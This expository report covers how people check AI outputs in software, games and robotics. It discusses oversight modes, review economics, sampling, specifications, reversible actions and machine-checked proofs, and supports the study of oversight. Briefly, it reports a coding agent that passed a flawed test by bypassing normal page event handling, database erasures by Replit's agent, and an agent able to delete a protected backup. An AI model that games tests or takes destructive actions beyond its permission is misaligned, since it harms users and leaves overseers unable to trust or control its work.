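# How people check AI outputs in software, games and robotics, what checking costs, and where it fails

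## What it means to check an AI output

People often check what artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce before they rely on it. A programmer reads AI-written code before it goes into a product. Staff at a game company investigate an automated cheating report before they ban the player. Engineers test a robot before it works near people, then watch it while it does. An *output* is anything an AI system produces that someone may rely on, such as code, a move in a game, a verdict or a physical action. *Verification*, or checking, means finding out whether an output meets its requirements, using evidence other than the system's own assurance. A *reviewer* is a person who checks an output and can accept, reject or correct it.

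### A refund function that passes its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave volunteers a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit code by itself. One task involved a billing function that computes a total from each member's approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The researchers had planted an error in some of the agent's answers. The faulty version treats a refund as a cancellation and leaves it out of the total instead of subtracting it. If a member pays 40 dollars and gets all of it back, the function returns 40 instead of zero. The code still passes the automatic checks required before hand-off, because they cover only basic functionality. The researchers told the volunteers about this limit at the start.

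The requirements for the function are its *specification*, a statement of what the output must and must not do. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, known independently of both the AI and the reviewer. The researchers have it here because they planted the error themselves. In ordinary work nobody has the ground truth, so the reviewer has to produce some evidence, for instance by running the function on one charge and one equal refund to check whether the result is zero.

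An error like this one, which triggers no alarm and passes the available automatic checks, is a *silent defect*. The researchers also prepared a loud version of the same task, in which the function returns an empty result despite valid charges. The checks fail at once, so nobody has to suspect a problem to catch it.

A reviewer who accepts the faulty refund function commits a *miss*. People often miss silent defects, even when they feel sure of their work. A *false alarm* is the opposite mistake, as when the reviewer sees a correct total of zero, takes it for a bug and rejects a good function. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong outputs that a check catches. If 10 of 100 outputs are wrong, and a reviewer catches 6 of them but also rejects 9 of the 90 good ones, the detection rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. This reviewer accepts 85 outputs, 4 of which are wrong, and rejects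 15, 9 of which are good. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%.

Checking an AI output requires a good specification to check it against. Zietsman (2026) argues in *The Specification as Quality Gate* that without one, a reviewer can compare code only with itself, not with what it was meant to do. One of his examples is a function that gives jet aircraft 45 minutes of reserve fuel and piston aircraft 30, the reverse of the international rule. The code runs, the numbers look plausible, and nothing in the program reveals the error. Zietsman is writing about AI reviewers, but his argument applies equally to a person who doesn't know the rule.

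Tests are a poor substitute for a specification if nobody has checked the tests. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes an automated test that typed into a web page before the page was ready for input, so the text disappeared. No real user behaved that way. The coding agent had been told to satisfy the test, so it built the test's mistake into the product by bypassing the page's normal event handling.

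### Three jobs with the same name

"Human oversight" can refer to different kinds of work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines it as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. The European Union's AI Act is about as broad. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop it (European Commission, *Article 14*). They must also stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of looking for independent evidence. These duties take effect in December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A person could meet the Act's wording in at least three ways: by reviewing finished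 work, approving actions in advance, or supervising a system while it acts.

Someone who reviews finished work can see the whole output. In software this is usually a *pull request*, a code change that its author submits for review before it merges into a project. The reviewer sees any test results and a diff, which shows the lines added and removed, and can also run the code. One of the 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) goes through an agent's diff as he would a colleague's, starting with the overall shape, then the important areas, then the small things. Reviewers have time for this. Google's *Speed of Code Reviews* sets a limit of one business day for each response, and the whole review may take longer.

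A person who approves an action in advance has much less to look at. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Manual mode in which it pauses for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, as Anthropic's *permission modes* explains. The person has to predict what a proposed command will do, because it has not run yet. The program waits for an answer, so there is no time limit, but the person is usually trying to get their own work done and each pause delays it. A user can also approve a whole plan before the agent starts editing. In recent versions, interactive sessions start by default in an "auto" mode, where a second AI model reviews actions instead of the person, and a developer who wants to give approvals personally has to choose Manual.

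A *supervisor* watches a system while it acts and can intervene. With a coding agent the supervisor may have an action log and a running account of the model's reasoning; with a fleet of warehouse robots, a dashboard of aggregate figures and some camera feeds. The view keeps changing, and the machine sets the pace. In the framework that Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues set out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. Supervision can prevent a particular harm only if all of that fits into the time before the harm occurs:

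time to notice + time to assess + time to decide + time to intervene < time until harm

Suppose a robot moves at two metres per second and its supervisor needs two seconds from noticing a problem to pressing stop. The robot travels four metres before the supervisor presses stop, and then farther as it brakes. If a person in its path is three metres away, the robot reaches them before the supervisor can press stop, however closely the supervisor is watching.

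Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish these arrangements by asking what happens if the human does nothing. An approval requirement is a "gate", because there is no result without the human's contribution. A power of veto is a "switch", because the system carries on by default and the human can redirect it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens put the two on neighbouring levels of the automation scale they published in 2000. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to object. This one-level difference matters when the reviewer is away, because the computer waits at level 5 but acts at level 6 once the time runs out.

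Much of the literature describes the same difference using the terms "in the loop" (approving each decision) and "on the loop" (monitoring and stepping in). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance afterwards. This periodic review can improve a system's later decisions, but it comes too late to stop those that have already taken effect.

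One person may hold several of these positions at once. In an example from Baum and Laux, a self-driving car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for any driver to correct. A human can only adjust the braking's sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux would reserve the term "human oversight" for people who stand outside the decision and have the preparation and means to intervene. On their account, someone who must click "approve" every time, and does so without judgement, carries out a step in the process without overseeing it. Common usage is looser, but under any definition, a recorded approval doesn't show that the person checked the output.

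### Why checking can be easy, hard or impossible in time

How much a person can find out by checking also depends on the output. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, collects examples of tasks that are far easier to check than to do. Sudoku is the plainest. A finished grid is right if each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 and the printed clues are still in place. Checking this takes 27 quick inspections and a glance at the clues, however hard the puzzle is to solve. To solve a puzzle with 50 blank cells, a person has to find the right one of 9⁵⁰ ways to fill them in, roughly a 5 followed by 47 zeros. A good solver rules out nearly all of these without trying them, but doing so takes much more work than checking the finished grid.

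The difference between producing an output and checking one is the work of searching for it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any method of checking can also be used to produce outputs, though slowly, by proposing candidates and testing each until one passes. Whether that search can be avoided in general is the P versus NP question, a central problem in theoretical computer science.

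Code changes often lack the Sudoku grid's advantage of being much quicker to check than to produce. Wei's example is a data-processing program written by someone else, where following the code closely enough to know that it works takes as long as writing it. Part of the reason is that a checker can look at all of a Sudoku grid but can't test a function on every possible input. Accepting the refund function means accepting that it works on every list of transactions it will ever receive. A single list with a charge and an equal refund would prove the function wrong in seconds, but the hard part is thinking of that list.

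The problem is worse in security, because attackers are also looking for the one bad input. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) notes that code that is fairly simple to write may still need a full security audit, or an exhaustive mathematical proof about its behaviour, to show that it has no vulnerabilities.

Wei also counts a website like Instagram as easy to check, because any layperson can quickly see whether it works, even though a team of engineers needs years to build it. This seems too broad, since a layperson can check only what a visitor sees. Someone clicking around a billing site would find that the pages load and the charges appear, but might never learn that refunds go missing. Wei is more persuasive in arguing that preparation can make an output easier to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and test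 cases with wide enough coverage do much the same for a programming exercise.

Some outputs can't be checked in time, however much effort the reviewer makes. Another of Wei's examples is a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment, but it would take years to establish whether it is good for a general population. A reviewer who has a week can examine the reasoning behind the proposal, or run a short trial and weigh people at the end. Neither check measures the long-term effect, and the results may or may not correlate with it, so whoever approves the diet on that basis is still guessing about its long-term effect.

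*Scalable oversight* is the research problem of supervising AI systems effectively with limited human attention. This includes supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. This definition combines one by Amodei and co-authors (2016) with one by Bowman and co-authors (2022). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) includes both.

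Volume and difficulty are separate problems in checking AI output. A reviewer who would understand any one simple refund function can still be unable to check a thousand of them. Bodkin and colleagues think that volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand.

### Software, games and robots

The same vocabulary covers all three domains, but the evidence available to a reviewer and the consequences of a miss differ a good deal.

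| | Software | Games | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What people check** | Code changes and the actions of coding agents | Moves, AI-made levels, cheating reports | Plans and movements, before and during work |
| **Where ground truth comes from** | Running the code and comparing the result with the specification | Exact calculation for some positions; rules and game records; for cheating, often nothing conclusive | Measurement in the physical world |
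| **Whether people can undo an error** | Often, by restoring the earlier version; a data leak is permanent | Often, by lifting a ban or withdrawing a level; a missed tournament is gone | Often not, once something has hit something |
| **What is at stake** | Money, data, services people depend on | Money, accounts, competitive fairness | Injury, damage, lost work |

Games are included in this report partly because people have money, accounts and competitive standing in them. A wrongful ban can cost a player years of purchases, and an undetected cheat can take prize money from someone who played fairly. Games are also included because the correct answer can sometimes be computed. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta solved checkers, proving that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, and chess players have tables that give the exact result of positions with up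 to seven pieces. A reviewer can use such a table to determine with certainty whether an AI's move threw away a win. The table is far less help with a cheating report, because it shows which moves win but not whether a person or a program chose them.

Of the three fields, software has the errors that are easiest to undo, as long as they stay inside the code, because developers can go back to an earlier version. They cannot always do so once an agent acts on live systems. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite database erasures by Replit's coding agent as examples of irreversible errors. A robot's errors may also be impossible to undo whenever it moves. Engineers can repeat a trial in simulation as often as they like, but the simulation may be wrong, and checking it requires measurements from a robot that is already moving.

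## Deciding how much checking an output is worth

Checking costs time and money, and much of it goes to outputs that were right all along. A check is worth making if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, d the detection rate, L the loss that catching an error avoids, and c the cost of the check. People who skip the check expect to lose p × L per output. People who make it pay c, and they still lose L when the output is wrong and the check misses the error, which has probability p × (1 − d). Checking is therefore cheaper when c + p × (1 − d) × L is less than p × L, which simplifies to:

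p × d × L > c

Suppose 2% of the changes to a billing system contain an error that costs $10,000 once it ships, and reviewing a change takes $60 of an engineer's time. A detection rate of 0.4 is realistic for silent defects, since volunteers in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues resolved 28 of 71. A review then saves 0.02 × 0.4 × $10,000 = $80 on average, which is $20 more than it costs.

Suppose a better model halves the error rate to 1%. The benefit of each review falls to $40, less than its $60 cost. Over 1,000 changes, the team would spend $60,000 on reviews to catch four of the ten errors and save $40,000. Reviews break even at an error rate of 1.5%.

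Two of these quantities are easy to misjudge. Any cost of repairing a caught error has to be subtracted from L, and c includes more than the reviewer's time. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) counts test runs, security analysis and rework as part of a "verification tax" on AI-written code. The rule also uses averages, so it treats a sure loss of $100 and a 1% chance of losing $10,000 as equal, although the second is worse for someone whom a $10,000 loss would ruin.

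False alarms add to the cost of checking. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a share f of the correct outputs, and each false alarm costs F, the check pays only when p × d × L is greater than c + (1 − p) × f × F. Suppose each false alarm in the original example costs $300 because the author has to defend or rewrite good code. A false-alarm rate of 5% then adds about $15 per output and leaves an advantage of only $5, while a rate of 10% makes the check lose money.

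Reviewers vary widely in how many defects they catch and how much correct work they reject. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) compared several AI models as reviewers of scientific code with planted defects. The models caught between 31 and 46 of 47 defects, and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 correct changes. The three that caught the most defects also rejected the most correct code. Each false rejection used up one of the five submissions allowed and required another review.

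### How long to keep looking

A reviewer also has to decide when to stop checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search with diminishing returns. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, a missed error takes up 600 minutes later, and repairing a caught one takes 10. Catching an error then saves 590 minutes. The first minute of checking has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding an error if there is one, so it saves more time than it takes only if the error rate is above 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%.

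Above that threshold, the reviewer should keep checking until the chance of an undiscovered error falls to 0.85%. That takes about 12 minutes if 10% of outputs are wrong, and about 4 minutes if 2% are. Either way, 0.85% of the outputs are released with an error. In this model, a better AI system makes checking faster, but it doesn't reduce the errors that get through until it is so good that checking isn't worthwhile.

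To decide how much to check, the reviewer needs to know the error rate. If the true rate is 10% and the reviewer believes it is 1%, the reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes per output but actually loses about 33 because of the extra missed errors. Lijo tested the effect of misstating the rate to an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. No wrong figure got through when the prompt gave the true rate, but 22.5% of the briefs still had one after review when the prompt put the rate at 3%.

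### The limit that review puts on speed

Review time also limits how much work AI can save. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark consists of tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document, which professionals had done themselves. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, considered an expert who asks a model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough:

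expected time = model time + review time + (1 − w) × human time

Here w is the share of acceptable drafts. On the 220 tasks analysed, the human work took 404 minutes on average and a review took 109. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, needed about 4.5 minutes, which made it about 90 times faster than the human before counting review. Graders preferred its work to the professional's 39% of the time, so w is 0.39. If the expert reviews one draft and does the task by hand when the draft is unacceptable, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which makes the expert 1.12 times faster. If the expert instead keeps requesting and reviewing new drafts until one is acceptable, the average is 113.5 ÷ 0.39, or 291 minutes, and the expert is 1.39 times faster.

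These figures describe a 2025 model, but the formula applies to other models too. Trying one draft saves time only if w × human time exceeds the time needed to generate and review the draft. With GPT-5's times, at least 28% of drafts must be acceptable. For GPT-4o, an older model, only 12.5% were, and using it made the expert slower than working alone.

Better models raise w, but even a perfect model doesn't eliminate the time spent on review. Lijo points out that if an expert reviews every output, 404 minutes of work can shrink to 109 at best. The speedup therefore cannot exceed about 3.7 times, however fast or accurate the model is. Including GPT-5's generation time lowers the limit to 3.56 times.

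Several assumptions go into that number. Patwardhan and colleagues had no measurements of ordinary review, so they used the time graders took to assess a deliverable for the first time. A reviewer who knows the kind of task may need less time. They also counted a draft as acceptable only if it beat the professional's work. This is probably too strict, since graders most often described GPT-5's losing drafts as "acceptable but subpar".

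The effort of fixing a failed draft matters even more. Patwardhan and colleagues assume the expert starts again from scratch. If repairs took no effort, GPT-5's gain from a single try would be 3.56 instead of 1.12. The gain in any real workflow lies somewhere between the two.

Finally, the calculation assumes perfect review. A reviewer who misses errors finishes in the same 109 minutes, but someone else has to deal with the errors later. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge leaving out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Graders rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts as catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud.

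The two ways to raise the ceiling are to shorten each review and to review fewer outputs. Halving the review time would double the ceiling to about 7.4. Reviewing one output in four would raise it to nearly 15 but would leave the other three unchecked.

### Which tasks go unchecked

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models that choice for a whole economy. Each task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is an expert's wage, multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the work was right and divided by the expert's experience. A compiler reports some programming errors in milliseconds, whereas an investor may wait years to learn whether a decision was good. Experience makes checking faster but also raises the wage.

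Firms use AI for a task when that costs less than a human worker, and they check the result only if checking fits their budget. The two conditions produce four zones:

| | **Checking fits the budget** | **Checking costs too much** |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper than a person** | Safe Industrial Zone: AI does the work and people check it | Runaway Risk Zone: AI does the work and much of it goes unchecked |
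| **A person is cheaper than AI** | Human Artisan Zone: people do the work and others can check it | Pure Tacit Zone: people do work that others can hardly check |

As AI becomes cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top row. If checking them still costs the same, more of them end up in the Runaway Risk Zone.

How much a firm spends on checking depends on who bears the loss. In the billing example, a $60 review prevents $80 of expected loss. If the firm pays for only half of the damage and its customers absorb the rest, the review saves the firm only $40, so the firm will skip it. Catalini and colleagues expect liability and insurance to increase checking because they make firms pay for more of the harm. "If we do not invest in verification, we're accumulating hidden risk," Catalini says in Murray's MIT Sloan article, *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*.

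The argument is strongest if human checking capacity is fixed, though it isn't completely fixed. Catalini and colleagues accept that training and tools that reveal failures sooner can increase it, but they expect it to grow much more slowly than AI output. It might even shrink, because people learn to check work by doing the routine tasks that AI is taking over.

Evidence from one software company suggests that review capacity grows more slowly than output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers after management set a target of doubling their output with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled, and the company kept up mostly by letting work skip human review.

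*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) finds no evidence that using AI in review eliminates the difficulty of handling more pull requests. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code.

It is less clear that the unchecked work did damage. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and they saw no jump in follow-up bug fixes. Both measures would miss a defect that nobody has noticed yet. But the company may have been right to stop reviewing some changes, if reviewing them cost more than it saved.

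### How long review takes in software

Estimating c is hard because most studies have timed the whole task rather than the checking alone. In 2023, Peng and colleagues found that developers with GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, finished a small programming task in 56% less time. The study did not measure how long a colleague would need to review the result.

In early 2025, the research organisation METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools than without (METR, 2026). The developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, according to a table from the trial that the programmer Simon Willison discussed on his blog. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

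METR began a second trial in August 2025. In the raw results, returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new ones took 4% less, though the uncertainty range for each figure included no effect. METR considers these estimates unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and those who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long any one task took. METR thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026 than in its first trial.

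Newer studies come closer to measuring review. A study by He and colleagues found that AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer between first human review and merging, after accounting for the author, the month and the size of the change. This is elapsed time, so it includes waiting, and the changes the company labelled "created by AI" may differ from the rest in other ways. He and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which agent-authored pull requests merged faster than others, though reviewers accepted fewer of them.

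Surveys suggest that writing code has sped up more than reviewing it. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, and in the second round 82% said that writing code took them less time. Reviewing was the only activity that didn't take less time on average.

Code review usually takes 10–15% of working time, according to *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026). Some of the work of dealing with AI output falls on people who didn't use the AI. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports that 55% of 299 respondents had handled colleagues' work that they suspected was AI-generated, which took a mean of 1.6 hours a week.

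Developers can spend a lot of time watching an agent without checking its output. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, recorded the screens of ten experienced developers and grouped the developers into four groups by their results and their understanding of the code. The groups spent 11% to 38% of the session watching the agent work and 0.7% to 7.7% viewing code. One developer passed 112 of 136 tests but could not explain the solution and had not "really" looked at any files. The percentages are only illustrative, because the study had ten people and two of the groups had just one person each.

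Dissanayake and colleagues timed volunteers on tasks with a planted error. The volunteers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The five-minute difference includes time spent fixing the defect, so it doesn't measure how much extra reading is needed to catch one. A team that wants a usable value for c will have to time its own reviews and record reading separately from repairs.

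### Checking a sample

When checking every output would take too much time or money, a team can check a random sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. If a share p of all outputs is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1% and a sample of 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A sample of 300 with no errors is therefore unlikely if 1% or more of the outputs are wrong.

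If you check n randomly chosen outputs and find no errors, you can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, because the rule accepts a one-in-20 chance of being wrong.) So 300 clean outputs support the claim that the error rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support the claim that it is below 0.1%, but neither sample shows that there are no errors. If one of the 300 turns out to be wrong, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

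Lijo uses this rule to decide when a reviewer may stop checking. With his threshold of 0.85%, the reviewer may stop after 352 drafts in a row without an error. In his experiment with financial briefs, the drafting model made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below 2.1%. At the costs he had set, review was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so the reviewer could have stopped. He adds that 140 is a generous count, because the briefs drew on only 20 sets of company filings and so were not fully independent.

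The rule also depends on the reviewer finding every error in the sample. If the detection rate is 0.4, finding no errors in 300 outputs supports only an error rate below 2.5%. A sample needs more careful checking than everyday work, and this is practical because there are fewer outputs to check.

Even a flawless check of the sample reveals little about rare disasters. Suppose one output in 100,000 causes a loss of $10 million. The expected loss is $100 per output, the same as if 1% of outputs each caused a loss of $10,000. But a sample of 300 has a 99.7% chance of containing no disaster, and showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean outputs. Developers of self-driving vehicles have the same problem when they try to demonstrate safety through test mileage alone.

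The system may also change before the sample is complete. A team that checks ten outputs a week needs 30 weeks to reach 300. At the company that He and colleagues studied, three major new models came out in less time than that, between September 2025 and February 2026. Strictly, the count starts again with each new model or new kind of task.

A sample that isn't random can mislead at any size. Suppose 90% of a team's outputs are easy, with an error rate of 0.1%, and the other 10% are hard, with an error rate of 8%, so nearly 0.9% of all outputs are wrong. If reviewers pick whatever is quick to read, they will see only the easy outputs and conclude that errors are about nine times rarer than they are. METR's second trial had a similar problem, because 30% to 50% of its developers withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Choosing outputs with a random number generator prevents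 this bias, and sampling the hard ones separately shows how much higher their error rate is.

### Sorting outputs by risk

The rule for a single check also shows how to divide attention between different outputs, because p × d × L is the most that a check can be worth. The figures below are invented, with a detection rate of 0.4 throughout:

| **Output** | **Chance of error** | **Loss avoided** | **Most a check is worth** |
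|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording an internal help page | 5% | $50 | $1 |
| Changing the billing code | 2% | $10,000 | $80 |
| Deleting records from a live database | 0.5% | $500,000 | $1,000 |

The output least likely to be wrong can still deserve the most checking if an error in it would cause a much larger loss. Bhati recommends adapting review to risk. A high-risk change might need independent tests, security checks, approval from the code's owners, and a trial release to a few users first. A low-risk change to documentation needs far less.

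Being able to undo an error reduces L. If the team keeps a tested backup and can restore the deleted records within an hour, the loss might fall from $500,000 to $5,000, and the most a check is worth falls from $1,000 to $10. Making the backup may then be a better use of money than reviewing every command. But a backup helps only if someone notices the error in time. The faulty refund function from the earlier example is easy to replace, but it would keep producing wrong totals until somebody compared one with the actual payments.

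Sampling suits outputs whose errors are small, reversible and quickly noticed. Irreversible actions that could cause large losses need a check every time, before they take effect, because 300 earlier actions without a problem don't guarantee that the next one is safe. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may be merged without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer look at. A few random outputs from the low-risk group are also worth checking, because the person or program that sorted them can make mistakes.

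## Preparing outputs so that people can check them

A team can make a check cheaper, or help it catch more errors, by preparing the output before review. In the billing example, a $60 review that caught 40% of errors was worth making only if more than 1.5% of changes were wrong. If preparation halved the cost and doubled the detection rate, that threshold would fall to just under 0.4%. Preparation also has a cost, but a team can reuse one specification or test for many later changes.

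### Write the specification first

Someone who writes the specification before the code exists can't copy the code's mistakes into it. An *executable specification* consists of examples that a program can run, each with a starting situation, an action and a required result. An example for the refund function might start with a $40 charge and a $40 refund, have the function compute the total, and require a result of zero. The faulty version fails this example at once, which exposes the silent defect before anyone reviews the code.

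Zietsman tested how well AI models find bugs without a specification. In each of three experiments, he planted one bug in each of five Python functions and had the models review every function five times. The first set contained textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule, and Anthropic's model Claude caught all of them every time. The bugs in the second set broke the conventions of particular trades. Claude always caught three of them and caught a fourth in four of the five runs. It never caught the fifth, which was to interpolate interest rates linearly where bond markets use a log-linear method.

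The third experiment used four models, so each function received 20 reviews:

| **Rule the code broke** | **Reviews that caught the bug** |
|---|---|
| Electricity billing | 20 of 20 |
| When a "gas day" starts | 17 of 20 |
| Check digit in a ship's identification number | 15 of 20 |
| Reserve fuel for jet and piston aircraft | 5 of 20 |
| Which codes can't be a patient's main diagnosis | 0 of 20 |

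In all five runs, Claude missed the fuel error and presented the reversed figures as the international rule. Google's Gemini caught the error every time.

The executable specifications caught all 15 bugs, but Zietsman knew where the bugs were when he prepared the examples, and someone writing a real specification wouldn't. Each experiment also used only five functions. Even if a reviewer catches all of five randomly chosen bugs, their true detection rate could be as low as 55%, because a reviewer with that rate would still catch all five about 5% of the time. Zietsman's bugs weren't a random sample, and he describes his results as directional. He also tested no human reviewers, and a hospital's coding staff might well have spotted the diagnosis error.

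An accident in Zietsman's second experiment supports his argument. Comments in the original code stated the conventions, so the model could compare the code with the comments. He had to remove the comments to create the test he wanted.

Requirements can also get lost when people correct an agent over a long conversation. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends collecting the settled requirements and open questions in one document and keeping test results and error messages separate from it. The reviewer can then distinguish what the code was supposed to do from what happened while the agent worked.

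### Split the work into small changes

A large change with weak tests can be much harder to verify than to accept. The reviewer has to work out how several files behave together and guess at unwritten requirements. A small change with one purpose gives the reviewer less to work out.

Submitting code tidying separately from changes in behaviour is especially useful. Zietsman warns that an agent asked to make code more readable may remove a condition that looks unnecessary but handles a rare case. If the agent submits only the tidying, every existing test should give the same result as before. Some results are supposed to change when the tidying is combined with a new feature, and the reviewer has to work out which.

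Small changes also make errors easier to trace. If one of 16 successive changes introduced a fault, a developer can identify it in four tests by testing the middle version, ruling out half the changes, and repeating with the rest.

But two changes that are each correct can still cause an error when combined. Suppose one developer starts storing refunds as negative numbers, while another corrects the billing function so that it subtracts refunds. After both changes, a $40 charge and a $40 refund produce 40 − (−40), or $80 instead of $0, so somebody has to test the changes together. For the same reason, Jarmak cautions against tools that save time by testing only the modules a change touches, unless the tools also account for what else depends on those modules.

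### Attach evidence to each claim

Coding agents often end with a summary such as "refunds are now handled correctly". Jarmak suggests taking each claim whose failure would matter and asking what could prove it wrong. For the refund claim, one charge and one equal refund are enough. For a change to access rights, the check might be a test in which people without permission try to get in. For a change to a database's structure, it might be a trial run on realistic data, including the steps for undoing the change.

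The reviewer should be able to repeat the check, so the evidence needs to include the command, the version of the code and the raw output. A longer account of the agent's reasoning doesn't replace this evidence, because it takes time to read and gives the reviewer no new way to tell right from wrong. A confidence score such as "95% confident" is useful only if the reviewer knows which event it describes and how often outputs with that score turned out to be right.

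Real evidence can mislead reviewers too. Passed tests may lead them to approve an output faster, even when the risk lies in something the tests don't cover.

### Record what people have validated

*Provenance* is the record of where an output came from and how it changed. It should separate what an AI system generated from what a person has validated, because people may thoroughly check a file written entirely by AI and never check one written mostly by a person. A note that someone "reviewed" the billing code is of little use to the next reader. A more useful note would record that the reviewer ran the refund examples on a particular version and didn't look at currency conversion.

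Jarmak cites a 2024 eye-tracking study by Tang and colleagues in which developers who knew code was AI-generated put more effort into checking it and repaired it more successfully. Without a label, they could not reliably recognise such code. The study was small and used code samples only tens of lines long, so it is unclear whether labels would have the same effect on people who see them all day.

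Labels can also disappear when developers copy code between files or combine several changes into one. Jarmak advises teams to put a test label through these operations and check whether it is still there. Validation applies only to the version that the person checked, so teams can record a digital fingerprint of that version, which will no longer match the file if anyone edits it.

### Make actions reversible

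If the output is an action, people can prepare it so that its effects are visible beforehand and its mistakes can be undone. Jarmak's own commands for changing data do a *dry run* by default, which shows what would change but changes nothing until someone adds an "apply" option. The person approving a deletion can then read a list of affected records instead of predicting what the command will do. If the data changes before approval, the command should stop and produce a new list.

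Backups need protection from the system whose errors they are meant to undo. In one database incident that Jarmak describes, a single failure could reach both the live data and the backup. An agent told to leave the backup alone can still delete it, so access to the backup should require credentials that the agent doesn't have.

These safeguards can fail unnoticed. One of Jarmak's systems required an agent to reproduce a fault before changing any code, but the requirement wasn't enforced whenever a particular program was missing from the machine. A team can test for such gaps by rejecting an action in a safe environment and confirming that it isn't carried out.

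### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics has the most complete form of prepared evidence. A *formal proof*, as Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it, is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The number of steps is so large that computers generally do the checking. In Lean, the system most popular among mathematicians, the work goes like this:

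1. Someone writes the theorem's statement in Lean, usually with definitions from Mathlib, a shared library of more than 100,000 definitions.
2. A person reads the statement, and any definitions that experts haven't already vetted, and decides whether it means what mathematicians mean.
3. A person or an AI system writes the proof.
4. A small trusted program, the *kernel*, checks that every inference follows from the rules.
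5. Other programs confirm that the proof establishes the statement the person read, and list the axioms it assumes. This last step matters because a proof that simply assumed the theorem as an extra axiom would satisfy the kernel.

Lean can check a proof without anyone reading it, but a person still has to read the statement being proved, and small slips there can be serious. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog post, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. This looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

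On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof has 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Reading one line per second would take about 197 days without a break.

The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one sentence: for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Alpöge also proved the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, the statements of all five theorems come to about twenty lines.

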